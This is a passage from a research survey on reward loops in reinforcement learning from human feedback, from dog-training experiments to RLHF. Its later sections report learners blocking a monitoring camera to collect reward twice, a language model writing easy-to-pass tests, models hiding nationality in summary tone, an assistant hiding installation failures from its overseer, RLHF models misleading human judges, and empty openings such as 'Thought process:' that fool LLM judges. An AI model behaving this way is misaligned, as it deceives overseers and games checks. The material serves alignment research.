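A myopic learner, with γ = 0, is also immune to loops that take more than one step, because it never gives up a reward now to get one later. So people who create loops may intend their feedback as messages, or they may assume that a dog considers only immediate rewards. The trainers' answers about what dogs prefer are some evidence against the second explanation. Ho calculates that two scoldings followed by four praises are worth having only if the dog's discount factor is above 0.79. However, a trainer can think that a dog would like this sequence without expecting it to walk through the garden on purpose to get it.

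*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of discount factors. In the study, 791 people each trained three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog, in a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door, but the trainer had to teach it to head for the door from every tile, which meant first driving it away from the door and then reversing the lesson. Before giving a reward, half the trainers could see how it would change the dog's estimates.

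| Learner | Success, effect of reward shown in advance | Success, effect not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal trainer who knew how the learners worked could teach all the Q-learners equally fast, in 11 steps on average. Human trainers needed about twice as many steps even when they succeeded, and they did best with the most short-sighted learners. Letting them see the effect of a reward in advance made no detectable difference to their success rate.

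The action-signalling learners did much worse here than in the 2019 experiments, probably because they gave old feedback as much weight as new. Once a trainer had driven the dog away from the door, new feedback had to outweigh all the earlier feedback to bring it back. The Q-learners based 90 per cent of each new estimate on the latest experience, so they could change their behaviour quickly. Apart from this difference in weighting, the action-signalling learner is the same as a Q-learner with γ = 0.

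Few tasks require a trainer to teach the opposite of the goal first, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it does suggest that trainers mainly need a learner that responds at once and doesn't chase later rewards. It is harder to tell from how well people train such a learner whether they think it understands a message.

Studies of punishment provide more direct evidence that people use it to communicate. According to *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that caused the offender no loss but sent a clear message to work as well as one that did cause a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. If they saw punishment purely as an incentive, they would expect it to achieve nothing without a loss.

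### From the grid to real dogs and children

The trainers in the experiments by Ho and colleagues were online workers who knew that the dogs and the boy weren't real. The yard had nine tiles, and even in the interactive studies a trainer saw at most 100 moves. Rewards kept falling over the 12 days of the longer scripted experiment, so more time might have eliminated more reward loops.

The reward scale also prevented trainers from solving the problem with a large reward for entering the house, because the most they could give was 1. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, pacing back and forth is worth 2.4 if the trainer gives ordinary praise for each step forward and ignores the steps back, so a reward of 1 for entering is too small to outweigh it.

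Experience with real dogs didn't clearly help. Dog owners were no less likely to create loops in the first experiment, and in the eight-day experiment their loops gave more reward (1.16, compared with 0.44 for everyone else). In the longer version, though, people who had trained dogs reduced rewards faster once the dog knew the route. Ho made many such comparisons and warns against drawing firm conclusions from them.

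Real learners also want things that the trainer doesn't control. Fido may get full, get bored or want to be indoors, and any of these could end a loop that a program would repeat forever. Ho and colleagues left such motives out of their experiments. They point out that dogs and children are good at maximising rewards, so if people teach them as they taught the virtual learners, either the teaching often fails or dogs and children treat rewards partly as messages. The researchers did not test which of these is true, or whether parents create loops that their children exploit.

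Outside the laboratory, people who give rewards can usually also explain what they want. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game in which the teacher could send written messages. Praise or criticism appeared in 63 per cent of the rounds, and descriptions of what was good or bad in 34 per cent. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise and criticism as the learner's score improved. By then, the learner had some idea of the goal, whereas a dog trained only with biscuits has to infer the goal from them.

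It may also be possible to teach the trainers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between two short stretches of behaviour in a grid. One group learned to compare the total reward in each stretch, and another learned to compare how far each fell short of the best possible behaviour. A program then tried to infer the underlying rewards from their choices. The rewards inferred from the second group led to near-perfect behaviour more often than those inferred from an untrained group. The first group's training gave comparatively poor results. The participants were comparing finished stretches of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether similar lessons would stop a trainer from rewarding Fido every time he walks up the path.

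## How should a learner interpret praise?

People can't be relied on to remove the reward loops they create, so an engineer may do better to change how the learner uses their feedback. Fido paces because he adds up future biscuits and picks the route with the largest total. A learner that used the same biscuits differently might have no reason to turn back. Researchers have tried four main designs, which differ in how far ahead the learner looks and how it interprets a reward.

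### Looking only at the immediate reward

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER. The learner keeps a prediction Ĥ(s, a) of the feedback its trainer would give for action a in state s. When the trainer gives feedback h, the learner moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. This simplest version stores a separate prediction for every state and action. The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer gives no feedback, the prediction stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

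The rule has no discount factor γ, so the learner doesn't consider future ratings. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before rating it.

With γ = 0, the test for whether a lap is worth doing, L > (1 − γᵏ)F, reduces to r₁ > F, so the learner turns back only if the trainer rewards the first step back more than the step into the house. In the six-step loop that Ho and colleagues studied, a myopic dog would stop at the garden, where trainers punished it. But many of those trainers rewarded almost any step onto the path, and a myopic dog may still wander up and down if a step back earns as much as a step forward.

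Nine people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris, and by the third game the learners cleared about 66 lines on average. None of the earlier methods that Knox and Stone compared had cleared more than about 5 by then. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could teach the learner to play any better.

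### What happens when the learner looks further ahead

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier systems trained by people had all discounted future rewards unusually heavily. Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, one system gave a reward one second away only 13 per cent of its full value, because each step lasted 5 milliseconds.

They suspected this was because trainers give so much praise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines a game.

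So much praise makes reward loops likely, which Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, going round forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

In the experiments, each press of the reward key gave a reward of 1, so the trainer would need to give the equivalent of about fifty presses at the goal to make finishing equally attractive.

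To test this, Knox and Stone took the reward models learned from 19 people who had trained the car in Mountain Car, the task that Müller and Kudenko also used. New learners then practised for 4,000 episodes with each model as their only source of reward, using a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, learners trained with any of the 19 models performed as badly as possible, failing to get the car out of its valley within the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Many learners drove well at first and got worse with practice, while collecting more reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners trained at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles.

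The original trainers had been teaching a myopic learner, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train a simulated robot live in a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ), from 0 (fully myopic) to 1 (most far-sighted). Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). The trainers adapted to the learner, with all of them giving mostly positive reward at γ = 0 and most giving mostly negative reward at 0.99 and above. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a net gain in reward, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly negative reward.

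Giving only negative reward would remove every such loop but, like a high charge per step, it could teach the learner to fail early.

### Letting the rewards continue after the goal

A far-sighted learner avoids the goal because reaching it ends the supply of praise. The second design treats the task as continuing, so when the learner reaches the goal, it goes back to the start, and the rewards it earns from then on count towards its return as usual. It is as if Fido's owner carried him back to the gate each time he went in, and Fido had learned to expect it.

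Suppose each forward step in the five-cell corridor earns 1, there is no extra task reward, and entering cell 4 returns the learner to cell 0. Walking to the goal repeatedly then becomes the most rewarding loop. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while pacing from cell 3 is still worth only 49.7.

Treating the task as continuing also makes uniformly generous praise harmless. If a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward, the value of every policy in an endless task rises by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends after n steps, the extra is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is larger for longer episodes. But treating the task as continuing can't correct praise for the wrong steps. If the trainer in the corridor also gives 1 for each step back, pacing is worth as much as finishing, unless entering the goal earns something extra.

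Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form, with 107 trainers. Learners now succeeded at similar rates at every discount factor below 1, and the share that reached the goal all five times was highest at γ = 0.99.

That learner could update its estimate for every cell about 40 times between moves, which isn't possible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tested a learner that planned only by imagining routes from its current position. On average, it took 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the thorough planner. They suggest that praise was again responsible. All estimates start at 0, and the learner has to reach the goal to learn that going there is worthwhile. Until then, a little praise makes nearby cells look better than cells it has never considered, so it stays close to them.

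The car also did better when the task was continuing, but its performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7. In another grid, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. The thorough planner did best when the task was continuing. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the less thorough planner did better, perhaps because it was worse at finding reward loops. Knox and Stone therefore recommended myopic learning for practical use at the time, and continuing tasks for research into more capable learners.

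### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues had found that trainers rate the same move differently depending on how the dog behaved before. They built a learner around this, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state:

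A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose going forward leads to a return of 10 and going back leads to a return of 8. If the learner does each half the time, its average return is 9, so the praise for going forward should be 10 minus 9, or +1. Once it goes forward nine times in ten, the average is 9.8 and the praise should be only +0.2. When it always goes forward, the praise should be 0, so praise can fade without the learner forgetting anything.

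The learner has a set of adjustable numbers, θ, that determine the probability π(s, a) of each action. After feedback f, it changes them by

α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner tries some actions less often than others. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback really equals the advantage, the learner settles on a policy that no small change can improve.

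Real feedback only partly matches the advantage. The trainers in the study by Ho and colleagues kept rewarding steps along the path long after the dog had learned them, when the advantage would have been 0. This affects COACH less than a learner that adds up future rewards, because praise can barely make an action more likely when COACH already takes it almost every time.

A loop could still form because of how COACH handles delayed feedback. Its practical version gives earlier actions some of the credit for praise, and for ordinary praise that credit shrinks by 5 per cent for each action further back. If Fido's owner praises each step forward and ignores each step back, the praise also strengthens the step back that came just before. She would have to scold him for that step to cancel the effect. On a robot that acts 30 times a second, an action's credit falls to about a fifth within a second,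 but for a dog that moves one tile at a time, most of the credit would remain over a short loop.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several lessons. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how to use fading praise, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary trainers.

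In another test, weak praise undid a lesson under TAMER. The trainer rewarded the robot heavily for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one small reward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still again.

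*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) also treats human judgements as comparisons. Its method turns a trainer's live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, because people's standards change during a session. Bahrpeyma thinks the central lesson of this research is that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines why learning from people's choices often works well even when engineers mistake an advantage for a reward. If the advantage is measured against the best possible behaviour, it gives the same rewards as a perfect potential, so the learner can't earn a net gain by repeating a loop. But if all the advantage estimates are too high by the same amount, the learner can again gain by making the episode last longer.

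### Learning from silence

TAMER and COACH both ignore silence, although a trainer may use it deliberately. Some trainers reward correct actions and say nothing about mistakes, while others respond only to mistakes. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) introduced two learners that account for these habits, an approach called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL).

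Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, set out the model. The trainer has a policy in mind and misjudges an action with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. After a correct action, the probabilities are:

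- Reward: (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺)
- Punishment: ε(1 − μ⁻)
- Silence: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

For a wrong action, ε and 1 − ε are swapped. The learner then looks for the policy most likely to have produced all the feedback so far, including the silences. The table shows how often three kinds of trainer would be silent if they misjudged 5 per cent of actions.

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
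|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

Silence from a trainer who mostly rewards makes it about six times more likely that the action was wrong, while silence from one who mostly punishes is equally strong evidence that it was right. SABL must be given the trainer's habit in advance. The second learner, I-SABL, can infer it from how the trainer responds in situations where it has already learned the correct action.

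Like the action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues used, this learner has no reason to go round a loop. But repeated praise makes it more certain of what the trainer wants, which is a problem if the trainer makes the same mistake every time. At ε = 0.05, each reward multiplies the odds that an action is right by 19, and the model treats the trainer's mistakes as independent. Two rewards for the same wrong step therefore multiply the odds by 361, even if both come from the same misunderstanding.

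Loftin et al. found that people use a variety of training strategies, and that both learners mastered a simple task faster than methods that treat feedback as a number. The task had no long sequences of actions, so it couldn't show whether the learners would get stuck in loops.

For longer tasks, Peng and colleagues have the learner infer a goal. The learner starts with a list of possible goals and uses a planning program to find the best actions for each. A reward then counts as evidence for every goal the action would serve. Once the learner identifies the goal, it can act correctly even in places where the trainer has never given feedback.

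Thirty online workers used this method to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned 90 per cent of the tasks, and 20 of the 30 people taught it all six of their tasks. All 30 had already passed a training test, and the experiment did not test another kind of learner for comparison. The method also requires the right goal to be on the list and the learner to know enough about its surroundings to plan.

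### What a short horizon costs

A myopic learner can't work out a goal from the rewards it receives. If the door to cell 4 of the corridor needs a key from cell 0, praise for opening the door won't send the learner back for the key. The trainer has to know the key is needed and praise each step away from the door. Knox and Stone say this forces the trainer to "micromanage" the learner.

They measured part of this cost by testing robots that had learned the continuing grid task in changed situations, without further training. In the first test, they started the robots in ten cells away from the best route. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. In the second test, they blocked the usual route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of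 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0.7 or 0. The robots may also have had different amounts of experience in those ten starting cells, which could explain part of the difference in the first test.

### Leaving the foresight to the overseer

When a learner might find strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, a short horizon can be useful for safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training AI systems to maximise only the reward for the current step. That reward has two parts:

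r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the learner's reward has two parts. The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the task. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. As with TAMER, the overseer looks ahead for the learner, but Farquhar and colleagues have a different aim, which is to prevent undesirable plans whose steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. A learner that gets no credit for later rewards has no incentive to set up such a plan, even one the overseer would not notice.

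One test by Farquhar and colleagues resembles a reward loop. A learner has to push one of two boxes into a hole for a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An ordinary learner blocks the camera with one box, pushes the other in, then pushes in the first, collecting the reward twice. With approval based on the intended behaviour, a learner that considered only the current step pushed in one box and finished. As Farquhar and colleagues increased the number of steps it considered, the learner began to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the learner had to consider somewhat more steps to do the task at all, but even with large errors, there was a number of steps at which it did the task without cheating.

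In another experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was trained to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

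In a third experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. An ordinary learner encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality did not affect the model's performance.

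The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of a model made the decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval according to whether that decision was right. The learner went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should judge whether an action looks like a good idea, without seeing what it led to. This rules out methods like Prakash and Buvanesh's, which credits each step according to whether a helper model can finish from there.

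MONA does nothing about a single step that earns undeserved approval, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers. It also prevents a learner from discovering good plans that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo's famous move, which experts at first took for a mistake. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, when they thought it was still practical to monitor systems for cheating and correct the reward.

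Collecting a trainer's approval for every step takes a lot of work, so a practical version would probably use a model to predict it. Heath (2026) tried this in the task with the boxes in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original work, an ordinary learner cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while a MONA learner with exact approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between two models' predictions, one of whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other of whether it would lead to cheating.

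In the best run, the learner never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. A learner that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this isn't good evidence that predicted approval is safe. The run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The learner may have needed more training, or the predicted approval may have been too poor to teach the task.

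## What happens when the judge is a model trained on human preferences?

In a video game or a robot simulation, a learner may take millions of steps, too many for a person to judge one by one. The usual solution is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a small sample of the learner's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the learner trains on the predictions. The learner then gets a reward at every step, but each reward is a guess at what people would prefer, based on what they could see.

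### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, or says that they are equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model gives every moment in a clip a number. If these add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

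P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

With totals of 2 and 1, P is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The error is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so surprising choices change the model more. Meanwhile, the learner practises with the model's numbers as its reward. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

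With 700 comparisons, learners did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as learners given the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the learner's behaviour. For language models, people usually compare two complete answers to the same request, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same formula as a standard choice for language models.

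Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the same preferences can fit a model that rewards loops and one that doesn't. Suppose people prefer a clip of one step forward to a clip of one step back, and the model learns that the rewards differ by 2. Rewards of +1 and −1 fit their choices as well as +2 and 0. Before discounting, a step forward and back earns nothing under the first pair but 2 under the second, which may make pacing worth more than finishing.

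Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero. They also hid the end of each Atari game from the learner, because an ending can reveal what the task is. This turned the task into one continuous episode. In Knox and Stone's analysis, making a task continuous also made uniformly generous praise harmless.

### What a short clip can hide

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The people comparing clips made reasonable choices given a flat picture. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem, though the post gives no success rates.

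The robot hand is a case of imitation, but preferences can also reward repetition. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked contractors to compare 1.7-second clips. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learner therefore sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

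The contractors also preferred clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps hoping to lead it towards the goal, as Fido's owner did. Ibarz and colleagues report that these preferences instead created "reward pits", which trapped learners in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's own score has no penalty for dying. The learner became passive.

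To measure the effect of human judgement, Ibarz and colleagues also trained learners with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Human feedback was clearly worse in three of the nine games and better in only one. Some of the gap came from plain mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of the human labels.

Rewarding progress sometimes helped. In the driving game Enduro, a learner rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it can learn little from the score. Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and a learner trained on their preferences did better than a similar one trained on the score.

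### Keeping the reward model up to date

A reward model learns from what the learner has already done, but training takes the learner into new situations. Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which people compared clips of the learner's behavior only at the start of training. In Pong, the learner sometimes found out how to avoid losing points but not how to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered, and people made no new comparisons that could have corrected it.

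In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new learner on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model didn't significantly improve performance in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the model. Some of these loopholes came from rewards that the model timed imprecisely. Ibarz and colleagues don't say how many of the loopholes involved repetitive behavior.

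When the comparisons continued during training, the learner's score still dipped at times, but the loopholes didn't last. Once a trick became common, it appeared in the clips, and the judge could mark it down. Each game took 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the contractors' rate of 750 an hour. The work has to continue throughout training. In the runs with human judges, people labelled new clips about every six hours.

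According to Liu and colleagues, many newer reward models still become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also warn that a model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers may not predict how well it will work as a source of reward. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that an overseer can safely stop updating the model.

*PAWS* (2026) instead starts from comparisons that people have already made. People compare whole segments of behaviour, but the learner usually trains on the reward model's estimates for individual steps, which nobody judged directly. *PAWS* learns an advantage function from the comparisons, then updates the policy using whole segments, the same unit that people judged.

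### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Updating helps only if people can recognise a trick when they see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if they can't. In the paper's model, the overseer sees part of each attempt, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the attempt with the higher expected return. Ordinary RLHF then trains the learner to maximise the return that the overseer believes it achieved.

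Their main example is an AI assistant that has installed a graphics driver and could now try to install a second package. Suppose a failure with an error message carries a penalty of 5. The assistant can also switch off error messages, but a hidden failure carries a penalty of 10 because the overseer objects to the concealment. A successful installation looks the same whether error messages are on or off. If the overseer sees no message about the second package, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried to install it.

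An overseer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure will subtract 2 from the reward when the learner is silent. The learner therefore loses less reward by hiding a failure than by reporting it, even though hiding it is twice as bad. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the learner looks better to the overseer by making the overseer overestimate it more.

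If the overseer's suspicion rises above 50 per cent, silence looks worse than an open failure, and the learner stops hiding errors. But suspicion can also push the learner into unnecessary work. Suppose the second installation is so unlikely to work that the best choice is to stop after the driver. At 60 per cent suspicion, stopping looks like a loss of 6, which is worse than even a certain, visible failure. The learner therefore attempts a pointless installation to show that it has nothing to hide. This is called *overjustification*, where the learner gives up real return to stop the overseer from underestimating it.

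Lang and colleagues proved that whenever judging from partial evidence leads to a worse policy, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the overseer. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its average return as the overseer sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the overseer overestimates attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

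J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which means that E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both.

Potential-based shaping can't correct this, because it shifts the return of every attempt from the same starting point by the same amount, while the overseer's errors differ from one attempt to another. Lang and colleagues tried building the overseer's limited view into the reward model. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF missed the best policy, the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, the overseer's choices didn't contain enough information to distinguish a successful installation with error messages from one without them. The method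 also requires knowing what the overseer believes after seeing each possible log, which is hard to find out for a real person.

### Length as a sign of quality

People can see which of two answers is longer more easily than they can check which is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from *A Long Way to Go* (2023) in which a reward model learned from users' votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The language model trained against it produced long answers of lower quality.

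Lang and colleagues give an example of how a judge's doubts can lead an assistant to produce longer output. The assistant can install a package quietly or produce a long log that the overseer would rather not read. The installation works half the time. When the overseer believed that no message meant a 10 per cent chance that the package was installed, the assistant chose the long log. When the overseer put that chance at 90 per cent, the assistant skipped the installation, because the overseer already gave it most of the credit for showing no message. With the corrected reward model, the assistant installed the package quietly in both cases.

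A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty for length, but the size of the penalty matters, as it did for the charge per step in the corridor. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word, whatever the word contributes. A penalty of 0.01 per word cancels this exactly, so a hundred words of padding earn nothing instead of 1 point. A useful 50-word explanation that deserves 0.4 points gets 0.9 from the reward model, and the same penalty brings this down to the correct 0.4. A penalty of 0.02 per word would bring it down to −0.1, so the learner would leave the explanation out.

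The right length penalty may also differ between tasks, since a proof needs more words than a date. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people also approve of flawed answers that sound confident or flatter them, and a length penalty would do little to discourage those answers.

### More convincing, but more correct?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes language models more persuasive without making them better at the task. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether that choice was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program. The table shows the results before and after training.

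| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong human judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the story questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote.

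In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, rather than using a preference-trained reward model. They chose this reward because they noticed that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests. When they rewarded true correctness instead, which for programs meant passing all the tests (34 on average), the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. Checking outcomes works well here only because someone had already written thorough tests.

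In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never received the stories. The learner received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about 5,000 tokens long, which was too little to work out the answers to about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. When they ran the original code, the learner answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

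Chandna and colleagues then gave the judge and the learner the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent before training to 72 per cent after it. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full stories therefore made a large difference. But even with the cut stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have mattered.

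They repeated only one of the three experiments, and not the human study. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues say they withheld the stories on purpose, because real judges often have no time to check a long source. The experiment is therefore a fair test of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the judge lacks crucial information, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where engineers would try to give the reward model that information.

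The programming result has held up better. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have unintentionally pushed the model towards dense code that people found hard to check. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

### Judges that accept an opening line

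A judge can reward empty responses even when it has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that judge whether a learner's response matches a reference answer, rather than predicting human preferences. In one training run, the learner's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge consistently accepted as correct. A length penalty would have favored these responses even more.

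Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
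| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with openings added to its training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To train the last judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, but adding the first sentences removed nearly all the remaining errors. The new judge was still about as good at judging real answers. Its accuracy fell from 95.0 to 94.5 per cent on one standard test and rose from 82.5 to 84.4 per cent on a harder one.

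The extra examples cover only the start of a solution. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases near the end, such as those suggesting the model has checked its work, might mislead judges in the same way. A learner might then switch to another empty phrase, much as the Atari learners found new loopholes in a reward model that nobody was updating.

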